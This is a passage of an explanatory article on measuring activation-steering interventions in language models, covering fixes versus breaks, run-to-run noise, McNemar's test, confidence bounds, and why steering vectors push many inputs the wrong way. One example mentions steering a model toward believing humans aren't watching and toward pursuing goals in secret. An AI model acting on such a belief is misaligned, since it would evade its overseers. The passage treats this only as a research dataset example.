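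On Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen direction gave +79, while ten random directions averaged +25 and the best of them gave +50. The chosen direction failed this comparison on two other models. On Mistral-7B, it gave +12, less than the random average of +29. On Llama-3.1-8B, up to 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

Li and Li then ran a stricter test on three more models. They finalized the directions, thresholds and strengths before opening the test data, and targeted one kind of mistake, calling a tool when the model should decline. They also tried 59 random directions of the same size as the chosen one, using the same router, and none did as well. On Qwen3-8B, the chosen direction fixed 38 mistakes, while the best random one fixed 8.

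They had also preregistered ten conditions for calling a result a repair. Among other things, the chosen direction had to outperform the random ones, the target-hit rate had to exceed 50%, and the intervention could break at most 5% of right decisions. The last two conditions had to hold for both the measured rates and the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals.

| Model | Mistakes of this kind | Fixed | Moved laterally | Target-hit rate | Breaks among exposed right cases | Verdict |
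|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 73% | 0 of 6 | Admitted |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 58% | 1 of 50 | Declined |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 1 of 11 | Declined |

The net gains on the two Qwen models were almost identical, 40 and 39, when counted over the whole test set. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because their confidence intervals included target-hit rates below 50%, so lateral moves might actually outnumber fixes. Both verdicts reflect insufficient evidence, and a larger test might have changed them. An eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, never reached the steering stage because it had 29 correct decisions of the required kind and the minimum was 30. The four models in the earlier experiments have no verdict because Li and Li wrote the conditions after those experiments.

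The 5% limit applied only to the break rate over all right decisions, which is the more lenient of the two rates, so a harmful intervention could pass. Suppose the router on Phi-3.5-mini had exposed 20 right decisions to steering instead of 93, and steering had broken 11 of them. The break rate over all 264 right decisions would be 4.2%, within the limit, although steering would still have broken more than half of the right decisions exposed to it.

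Li and Li acknowledge this. They had chosen the denominator before the first preregistered test and did not want to change the rule after seeing results, so they report the exposed rate alongside the verdict. They say that a similar limit on the exposed rate would have turned the one admission into a decline, because six exposed cases are too few. The verdict on Qwen3-8B therefore supports a claim about the whole system, including the router, on prompts like those in the test. It doesn't establish that the steering is safe when applied to decisions that were already right.

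### When a break costs more than a fix saves

Even with the right denominator, a rate treats every break as equally serious. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, assign separate costs to fixes and breaks. Their setting is a large collection of stored predictions, such as photo labels, that a new model could revise. Nobody knows the true labels, so they estimate how likely each one is. They replace an old label only if

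P(new label is right) / P(old label is right) > cost of a break / benefit of a fix.

If the new label has a 60% chance of being right and the old one 20%, a fix is three times as likely as a break, so the replacement is worthwhile only if a break does less than three times as much harm as a fix does good. The remaining 20% is the chance of a lateral move, where both labels are wrong, which is assumed to do no harm.

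The same reasoning applies to a finished experiment. If a break does k times as much harm as a fix does good, an intervention is worthwhile when it produces more than k fixes per break. With k = 3, the result on Phi-3.5-mini is a net loss (107 − 3 × 52 = −49), while the result on Qwen2.5-7B is still a net gain (92 − 3 × 13 = +53).

Whether a router is worth using can also depend on how much harm a break does compared with the good a fix does. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Li obtained a larger net gain without the router, 94 instead of 79. They report 5.27 fixes per break without it, which implies about 116 fixes and 22 breaks. Removing the router therefore added 24 fixes and 9 breaks, so the router is better if a break does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a fix does good.

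Some kinds of mistake are often more harmful than others. Suppose a model screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are dangerous. It misses 20 of the dangerous ones and raises 90 false alarms. An intervention that makes it more likely to call a message harmless removes 45 of the false alarms, but the model now misses 15 more dangerous messages. The net gain is 30, and accuracy rises from 89% to 92%. But if a missed danger is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the intervention prevents 45 units of harm and adds 150.

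An overall break rate would hide this. The 15 breaks are only 1.7% of the 890 messages that the model had classified correctly, but they are 19% of the 80 dangers that it had caught. Dividing the breaks in each category by the number of cases the model had classified correctly in that category shows the problem. If only the final mistakes matter, the net change in each category is enough. Here, missed dangers rise from 20 to 35, and false alarms fall from 90 to 45.

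Counting fixes and breaks separately matters when losing a right answer does harm beyond the drop in accuracy. Träuble and colleagues give the example of drivers who have learned when a car's autopilot is safe to use. If an update makes the autopilot fail in one of those situations, the drivers may not be ready to take over. Adam and colleagues make a similar argument about decision support, where people come to trust a model on the cases it usually gets right.

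Lateral moves can also do harm or good. In the earlier flight example, the model should have declined, but it called a tool before steering and asked an unnecessary question after. If the tool booked flights rather than just searching for them, asking the question would be a much less harmful mistake than calling the tool.

When it is hard to say how harmful the errors are, a researcher can limit the number of breaks and then look for the most useful intervention within that limit. Zhang does this for a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and should choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. The method, ReFrain, uses a linear probe on the model's output scores to decide when to replace an answer with "none of the above", and it doesn't change the activations. On answerable questions, it can therefore break right answers but can't fix wrong ones.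 Zhang limits breaks rather than the fall in accuracy because fixes can hide breaks. A competing method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but it broke 62 answers and fixed 41.

The next table converts Zhang's percentages into counts. The test had 5,052 unanswerable and 5,626 answerable questions.

| Setting | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Right answers broken |
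|---|---|---|
| Without ReFrain | 2,760 | 0 |
| No breaks allowed in calibration | 3,129 | 0 |
| Breaks up to 0.5% allowed in calibration | 3,741 | 8 |
| Probe's default threshold | 4,656 | 298 |

Moving from the second row to the third adds 612 correct refusals and 8 breaks, which is worthwhile unless a break is extremely harmful. Moving from the third row to the last adds another 915 correct refusals and 290 breaks, or about three correct refusals per break. That may still be worthwhile on this test, where nearly half the questions are unanswerable. If only one question in ten were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, the last step would add 18 correct refusals and 46 breaks per 1,000 questions, a net loss even if the two were weighted equally.

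## How can a real fix or break be told from chance?

The before-and-after table counts every answer whose mark changes between the run without the intervention and the run with it. Some of those marks would have changed anyway. Comparing two runs of the unmodified model on the same questions will often show some fixes and breaks.

### Why answers change without an intervention

Language models usually choose each token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature 0 the model should always pick that token (greedy decoding), while at any higher temperature the same question can get different answers.

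Chance can easily change a long answer even at a low temperature, because the model samples many tokens. If it departs from the likeliest token once in every 1,000 tokens, about 26% of 300-token answers contain at least one departure, and the rest of the answer builds on it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a study of medical exam questions, Liu (2026) ran an unmodified model five times at temperature 0.1 on 397 questions, many of which it was known to get wrong sometimes. The model answered 208 of them correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

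Even with greedy decoding, a model's answers can vary between runs, because computers round their results and so the order of additions matters. In a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy answers across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Runs diverged where rounding errors swapped the two most likely tokens.

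Calculating with 32-bit numbers helped a lot, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes custom software that produces identical outputs however the server groups its requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the problem is smaller for short answers and for models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

The program that marks the answers can make mistakes too. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, left out a set of 5,000 maths problems for one model because the marking program misread its answers and scored it close to zero. If steering had changed how this model formats its answers, the program might have recorded thousands of false fixes. Rerunning the unmodified model wouldn't reveal such an error, because the program would make the same mistake both times. The experimenter has to read a sample of the changed answers to catch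 it.

### The noise floor

Comparing two runs of the unmodified model gives a noise floor, which is the number of fixes and breaks to expect when nothing has changed. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability q on each run. The chance of a break, a right answer followed by a wrong one, is q(1 − q). A fix is the reverse and is equally likely, so random variation adds equally to both counts on average. It adds most when q is 0.5, where each has a 25% chance, and nothing when the model is always right or always wrong.

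Kübler and colleagues measured how many fixes and breaks occur by chance while studying whether more efficient ways of running a model make it perform worse. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 25,282 questions at temperature 0, ran the identical command again, and then tried several changes.

| Change | Fixes | Breaks | Answers that changed mark | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 163 | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
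| Different type of GPU | 363 | 327 | 2.7% | +0.14 points |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,106 | 1,095 | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| 8-bit attention calculations | 1,042 | 1,241 | 9.0% | −0.79 points |

The floor varied greatly between tasks. Of the 331 changes in the plain rerun, 328 were on maths problems, where 6.6% of the answers changed mark. The other three were all on one task, and the remaining four tasks had no changes.

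The last two rows have almost the same number of changes, but only the final row shows a net loss too large to attribute to chance. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the share of changed answers is a poor test of whether a model has got worse. That is right for overall accuracy, but the 8-bit weights and activations changed more than six times as many answers as the plain rerun did, which matters to anyone relying on particular answers.

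Other recent measurements cover a similar range. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated greedy runs on 6,596 differently worded school maths questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of marks changed, about equally in both directions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the largest difference between two runs of the same instruction ranged from 0% to 9.8%, depending on the task, software and server load, so a published floor is a poor substitute for rerunning the experimenter's own questions on their own equipment.

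Subtracting the floor from the two counts gives only a rough correction. If an intervention makes a model always correct on a question it used to get right half the time, the chance of a break on that question falls from the floor of 25% to zero. To check whether a particular fix is real, the experimenter can run the question several times with and without the intervention. A rise from one right answer in ten to nine in ten is good evidence, but a single wrong answer followed by a single right one is not.

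### Regression to the mean

A researcher who wants to correct mistakes may rerun only the questions the model got wrong. The model missed some of those by chance and will get them right on a second attempt with or without the intervention. This is regression to the mean, where cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the experimenter then repeats the test with an intervention that does nothing.

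| Type of question | Number | Right at first | Wrong at first | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Always wrong | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 50 | 50 |

If the experimenter reruns only the 300 failures, the useless intervention appears to fix 17% of them. Rerunning all 1,000 questions also reveals the 50 breaks, in answers that were right by luck the first time, so the net effect is zero.

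The error can be much larger when the selected failures are mistakes the model usually avoids. Liu studied a type of failure that, by definition, occurs only on questions the model answers correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts, among other criteria. Resampling would correct most of these mistakes without any steering, so a high fix rate on them alone would mean little. Liu avoided this problem by testing the interventions on a full set of questions.

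A researcher may have good reason to study only failures, for instance because each run takes a lot of compute. The researcher can then use one run to select the failures and a fresh run of the unmodified model on the same questions as the baseline. In the example, the fresh run would also get 50 of the 300 right, so the intervention would have to do better than that.

### What do control directions rule out?

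An intervention that changes far more answers than a rerun has a real effect on the model. But pushing the activations equally far in another direction might change as many answers, so experimenters repeat the intervention with control directions to check.

Comparing the chosen direction with random directions of the same size tests whether any disturbance that large would produce the result. If the chosen direction is no different from the random ones, it is equally likely to take any place when they are all ranked by their effect. With ten random directions, it has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of coming first. With 19, the chance falls to 5%, and with the 59 that Li and Li used in their preregistered tests, it falls to 1 in 60.

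Liu removed a direction associated with one type of failure from the model's activations, and accuracy on 300 questions fell by 3.9 points. Removing each of ten random directions instead changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.3 points. The chosen direction did more damage than any of the ten, but if it were no different from a random direction, that would still happen about 9% of the time. Liu reports a p-value below 0.02, but a figure that low depends on assumptions about how the effects of random directions are distributed, which are hard to check with only ten results.

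Outperforming random directions is also a fairly easy test to pass. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses, so it may do very little even if many meaningful directions would work as well as the chosen one. Comparing against a vector built for another purpose, such as the one Li and Li took from a different kind of mistake, is a harder test.

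Reversing the sign keeps the size and the axis the same but pushes the activation the other way. If both signs give the same gain, the benefit can't come from moving the activation towards the intended property. To check that the steering software worked, Liu tested a direction related to refusal on 50 borderline requests. The model refused four without steering, nine when pushed towards refusal at the most effective setting, and between three and five when pushed the other way. Seven requests drew more refusals with the push towards refusal than with the opposite push, and none drew fewer. If the sign made no difference, the chance of all seven going this way would be 1 in 2⁷, or 0.8%.

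Adding the vector at the wrong layer tests whether the choice of layer matters. A vector that works equally well at every layer might be directly raising the score of a certain answer. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so a neighbouring layer will probably give a similar result, and a distant one is a more informative control. Activations also tend to grow in later layers, so the experimenter may need to rescale the vector to keep its size relative to them the same.

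The experimenter should count fixes and breaks for the controls as well, because their net effects can also hide breaks.

### McNemar's test

Liu removed the same direction on the full test of 1,273 questions, which fixed 131 answers and broke 177. Accuracy fell by 46/1,273, or 3.6 points. McNemar's test (1947) calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference this large.

It uses only the 308 questions whose marks changed, because the other 965 contribute nothing to the difference. If the intervention had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, as in 308 tosses of a coin. We would expect 154 of each, with a standard deviation of √308/2, or 8.8. The 177 breaks are 2.6 standard deviations above that. The usual formula is

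(breaks − fixes)² / (breaks + fixes) = 46²/308 = 6.87,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives about 0.010, the value that Liu reports. If there were no net effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 100 experiments.

A standard test for two independent groups gives a different answer because it treats the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of 1,273 questions, one of which might happen to be easier. In Liu's study, the unmodified model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. For any starting accuracy in that range, the test gives the 3.6-point fall a p-value of about 0.06, so a researcher using the common threshold of 0.05 would miss it.

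That test is wrong because both runs used the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out when we subtract one accuracy from the other. The variance of the difference is

Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 Cov(before, after),

and the independent-groups test leaves out the last term. It also gives the same p-value for any two accuracies however many answers changed. With 46 breaks and no fixes, the fall would still be 3.6 points, but chance would be an absurd explanation. With 377 breaks and 331 fixes, McNemar's p-value would be about 0.08.

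Random changes between runs add to the counts of both fixes and breaks, and so to the denominator of McNemar's formula, which makes a given difference between the counts less significant. The test doesn't show how many of the 131 fixes and 177 breaks the intervention caused, and finding that out requires repeated runs.

Counting repeated runs of the same question as extra cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an intervention fixes 12 answers and breaks 6 among 100 questions, the p-value is 0.24. If the experimenter reran everything ten times with identical results and counted 120 fixes and 60 breaks, the p-value would drop to about 0.00001, although the reruns added no new information. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the runs for each question before comparing the averages.

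Averaging over runs can still make a test much more sensitive when answers vary between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise due to varying answers to the same question and noise due to the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first kind. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result with one run per model and no pairing. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

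### How precise are the two rates?

McNemar's test concerns the difference between fixes and breaks, but each rate also needs its own confidence interval. A good general choice is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate r among n cases, its 95% limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When Li and Li steered decisions in Phi-3.5-mini, the break rate was 55.9% (52 of 93), with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 66%, and the fix rate was 53.5% (107 of 200), with an interval of 47% to 60%. These samples are too small to show whether breaks or fixes were more likely.

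An experiment with no breaks at all does not show that the break rate is zero. If the true rate is b, the chance of seeing no breaks in n independent cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for b gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Right answers tested, none broken | Upper bound on the break rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 211 | 1.4% |
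| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. The 39% bound given earlier for the six right decisions steered in Qwen3-8B comes from the first row. Over all 211 of the model's right decisions, the bound for the whole system, including the router, is 1.4%.

### Showing that an effect is small

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that an intervention has no net effect. In the example with 12 fixes and 6 breaks among 100 questions, the gain is 6 points and the p-value is 0.24, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +14 points. The intervention might be useless or very useful, and 100 questions are too few to tell which.

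An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is small. The experimenter chooses a margin below which a difference would be unimportant, then tests whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin. At the 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the test for a gain and the test for a loss each allow a 5% error.

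Liu chose a margin of 2.5 points in either direction, half of what would count as an important difference. One steering method changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +2.0, so it passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 2 points, which is why researchers have to set the margin before anyone sees the result.

Even a convincing equivalence test on accuracy doesn't measure the number of breaks. Kübler and colleagues tested 8-bit weights and activations that changed accuracy by 0.04 points, and the 90% interval calculated from the counts is roughly −0.3 to +0.3. Accuracy was therefore equivalent within half a point, yet 1,095 right answers became wrong. To show that an intervention rarely breaks answers, a researcher needs a low upper bound on the break rate.

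### Choosing the best layer or strength

Researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result. Suppose they test 20 settings that all do nothing, and each measured effect has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the size of the error in Liu's experiment. The best of the 20 will appear to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average. Its fix count will tend to be too high and its break count too low, because choosing the best result favors settings where chance added fixes or removed breaks.

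Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, tried to improve a model's answers to questions about images. They ran the model a second time with simplified text activations and moved its answer scores away from those of the second run. When they used the best strength of this adjustment for each of six tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points. When they used one strength for all six, it rose by 3.3. On a task about relative depth, switching to the single strength turned a gain of 1.6 points into a loss of 2.4.

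Luck may not explain the whole difference, since the tasks may require different strengths. Paruchuri and colleagues call the higher figure an upper bound and run their significance tests on the fixed setting. A held-out set would help show how much of the difference is luck. Researchers would choose the layer, the strength and any threshold for each task on one set of questions, then count fixes and breaks on a second set that they did not use for those choices. If they adjust the strength after looking at the second set, it is no longer held out.

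### Checking the results as they come in

Repeatedly testing a growing sample also makes false positives more likely. Suppose an experimenter checks the p-value after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. An intervention with no net effect then has about a 19% chance of appearing significant at one of the ten checks, compared with 5% for a single check.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes a way to report patching, ablation and similar experiments with confidence intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks the results. The experimenter first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then gives each trial a score between 0 and 1. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error over all possible sample sizes, allowing 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) at size n, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of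 ever missing the true average. This makes the interval wider. After 1,000 trials, it extends 0.095 either side of the observed average, compared with 0.043 if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval excludes any m for which the gambler has reached 20. When the scores vary little, it excludes wrong values quickly.

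Asiaee tried both intervals on circuits of different sizes for the GPT-2 name-completion task. After 2,000 prompts, the simple interval extended about 7 points either side of the average recovery score, and the betting interval about 0.5. Establishing that the largest circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average took 1,875 prompts with the simple interval and 102 with the betting interval.

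The method also lets an experimenter concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. The experimenter then weights each result to correct for the uneven testing, so an intervention tested twice as often as planned counts half as much each time. Someone who scans many components and reports the best one still has to correct for that selection, for example by dividing the permitted error by the number of components.

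Asiaee points out that a valid interval doesn't make the score a good measure of the mechanism. The recovery score in the GPT-2 experiment, for example, sets all negative values to 0, so a patch that pushes the model the wrong way gets the same score as one that does nothing. Even a very precise average can therefore hide backfires. The same method would work if each break scored 1 and every other case scored 0. It would then give an upper bound on the share of breaks, and the experimenter could check that bound at any time.

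## How often does steering push an input the wrong way?

Steering pushes about a third of inputs the wrong way in Llama 2 7B, the model researchers have studied most closely for this purpose, even though its average effect is in the intended direction. The share ranges from 3% to 50% depending on the target behaviour. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, where the effect on every input is easy to measure.

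### From contrasting pairs to a score for each input

Most of these studies use Contrastive Activation Addition, a version of the averaging method described earlier in which the contrasting prompts are multiple-choice questions with different answers appended. For example, to steer a model towards believing that humans aren't watching it, an experimenter might use a question that asks whether the model would say it can pursue its goals better in secret, with the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes". The experimenter runs the question once with "B" appended, which matches the target belief, and once with "A", which doesn't. The difference between the two activations at the answer token is one training difference, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. The matching answer is A in half of the questions and B in the rest, so the effect of the letter itself should cancel out.

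To test the vector, the experimenter takes new questions with no answer appended, adds λs to the activation, and reads the logits of the two options. The score for one input x is the change in the logit difference:

Δm(x) = m(x) with steering − m(x) without steering,

where m(x) is the logit of the matching answer minus that of the other. The anti-steerable fraction is the share of test inputs that backfire, that is, for which Δm(x) is negative. The matching answer usually isn't a correct answer, because most of the datasets concern attitudes and opinions. The studies therefore count backfires rather than fixes and breaks.

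A shift of −0.01 adds as much to the anti-steerable fraction as a shift of −5. A vector with no systematic effect would push about half the inputs slightly the wrong way, so a fraction of 50% can mean that the vector does nothing useful rather than that half the inputs react strongly against it.

### Forty behaviours and two models

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to study this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets, most of them written by a language model to test traits such as political views, interest in science or willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they built a vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested the vector on the remaining 50%.

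Their score differs slightly from Δm. They steered each input at seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the logit differences, and called the slope the input's steerability. The slope can be positive even if the vector pushes the input the wrong way at the strength someone uses. Suppose the logit difference rises steadily from −3 at λ = −1.5 to +1 at λ = 0.5, passing through 0 without steering, then drops to −0.5 at λ = 1 and −1 at λ = 1.5. The slope is about +0.8, but steering at λ = 1 shifts the logit difference by 0.5 in the wrong direction.

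In every dataset, steering pushed some inputs the wrong way, giving them negative slopes, and in several datasets this happened to almost half of the inputs. Where steering worked poorly on average, the inputs often formed two separate clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In those datasets, the backfires were more than small fluctuations around zero.

Tan and colleagues found that the form of the question often predicted which inputs steering pushed the wrong way. In a dataset about accepting new goals, the model was easier to steer when the answer matching the behavior was B, and in one about self-awareness, it was easier when that answer was A. Across datasets, models also tended to be easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No".

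A bias like this can produce many backfires without affecting the average. Suppose a vector shifts every input by 1 logit towards the behaviour and by 2 logits towards whichever option is labelled B. The total shift towards the behaviour is +3 when B matches it and −1 when A does. If the letters are balanced, the average is +1, yet half the inputs move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training data, but the bias remained. The letter and the wording explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

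They also checked whether they had steered the worst datasets at the wrong layer. They searched again and found the same layer for almost all of these datasets.

### Seven ways to build the vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would produce a more reliable vector, using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind. They varied whether the prompts included the answer at the end, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives eight combinations, but one contains nothing to distinguish the two prompts in a pair, which leaves seven.

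Averaged over all the datasets, every type of prompt moved the logit difference in the intended direction, and none was clearly the best. But with every type, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, breaks the result down by how well steering worked on each dataset. The ranges in the table cover the seven types of prompt.

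| Datasets | Average shift | Inputs that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 logits | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some types | About half |

The seven vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, yet a dataset that was easy to steer with one type of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others. But Braun's thesis found that the individual inputs that responded best to one vector often weren't the ones that responded best to another, and the vectors built from worked examples alone were negatively correlated with many of the others. The same question can therefore move the right way with one vector and the wrong way with another, although both are meant to produce the same behaviour.

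### What predicts reliability?

Braun's thesis identifies two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual training differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average shifts and fewer backfires.

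Low agreement also makes the steering vector short, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical training difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones, which correspond to angles of about 60° and more than 75°. So even the most reliable steering vectors only roughly match the individual differences they average.

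The other predictor is how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering direction. The thesis measures this with

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ⁺² + σ⁻²)/2),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction, and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher values went with fewer backfires.

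Both findings are correlations across 36 datasets in one model, and the thesis says they don't establish a cause. In its comparison of prompts, adding instructions or worked examples made the training differences agree more closely but didn't make steering clearly more reliable. The added text is the same in every pair in a dataset, which probably makes the differences more similar whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. Low agreement is a useful warning sign when the prompt format stays the same, but raising agreement by changing the format doesn't seem to fix unreliable steering.

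### Variation between models

A method can also work in one model and fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals and ends with "Peru", the model will output "Lima". The experimenter extracts activations from prompts with examples and inserts them while the model processes a prompt that contains only "Peru". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, and it replaces the original activation. Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's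 accuracy with five examples in the prompt, on 11 tasks such as translation and finding antonyms.

| Method | Combinations of model and task that reached 50% of five-example accuracy | Combinations that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The last two rows are optimistic, since they use the best result from a search over settings for each combination.

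The third method, DoLa, adjusts the output probabilities by comparing them with those calculated from an earlier layer, without changing activations. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, didn't change the accuracy of several other models, and lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

These are accuracies over whole tests, so they show variation between models rather than between inputs. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or attention heads, and found no clear pattern. They also compared versions of OLMo from the ends of two training stages and found no significant difference. They suggested that training data might matter but didn't test this.

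Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Tan and colleagues compared two models and found a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the datasets came in exactly the same order of steerability. The same behaviours can be easiest to steer in two models even if one model responds much more strongly than the other. The two studies also used different methods and tasks.

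### Is one direction too simple?

Braun's thesis attributes steering's unreliability mainly to a mismatch between the method and the model. Steering adds the same vector to every input, but the change needed to produce the behaviour may differ from input to input. If so, the average of many such changes may suit few inputs.

Some nonlinearity is certainly involved. Suppose the model calculated its logits directly from the steered activation h, by multiplying it by a fixed vector w for each token. Adding λs would then change the difference between two tokens by

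λ(w⁺ − w⁻) · s,

which doesn't contain h. With "Yes" as the matching answer, for instance, every input would move by the same amount in the same direction. Real inputs differ because the steered activation passes through further layers, which respond differently depending on what else it contains.

This doesn't establish the thesis's more specific claim that some behaviours have no single direction, because variation could also arise if a behaviour had one direction that later layers used differently on different questions. A direct test would compare a fixed vector with one chosen for each input, and count how many inputs each method pushes the wrong way. *IDEEA* (2026) calls using one direction for all inputs a central limitation and proposes a method that adapts to the input, so the tools for such a test exist.

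*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a related predictor, based on how closely the model's representation of a concept aligns with the directions that determine its output. Across 24 sets of test concepts, closer alignment went with stronger steering. At some layers, the model represented a concept but steering had no effect. Alignment helps explain why some vectors do nothing, but not why others push in opposite directions on different inputs.

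### Is the strength wrong for some inputs?

A steering strength that is right for one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. The peak comes at a different strength in each context. They confirmed their predictions in experiments on eleven language models.

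However, their simplified model calculates logits directly from the steered activation, as in the formula above. As the strength increases, the logit difference between two given tokens therefore keeps moving in the same direction. A token's probability falls because other tokens overtake it. This can explain why strong steering produces poor text, but it can't by itself explain why the logit difference between two options rises on one question and falls on another.

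The required strength varies widely. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculated how far activations had to move for a probe to become almost certain that a concept was present or absent. The median strengths were between about 4 and 12, but the largest single strength was 249. These figures describe changes in a probe's output rather than in behaviour, and tests on behaviour suggest that strength is only part of the problem. Tan and colleagues found much the same pattern of steerability when they changed the range of strengths. In Braun's thesis, the lengths of the training differences varied about as much, relative to their average, in reliable datasets as in unreliable ones.

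Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, went further and chose a steering strength for each prompt by trying several and measuring the logit difference. The result improved on just over 77% of prompts. They define the logit difference in an unusual way, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for Llama 2 7B, but it suggests that adjusting the strength alone won't eliminate backfires.

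### Does the vector carry other features?

A steering vector may also contain features that the experimenter didn't intend to change. The answer-letter bias is the clearest example, because Tan and colleagues linked it to steering's effects on individual inputs.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards one of seven behaviours and measured the effect on the other six, at seven depths in each model. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to move each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29, and the degree of similarity barely predicted the size of the effect. These results are averages over many questions, so they show that vectors have side effects but not that the side effects cause the backfires.

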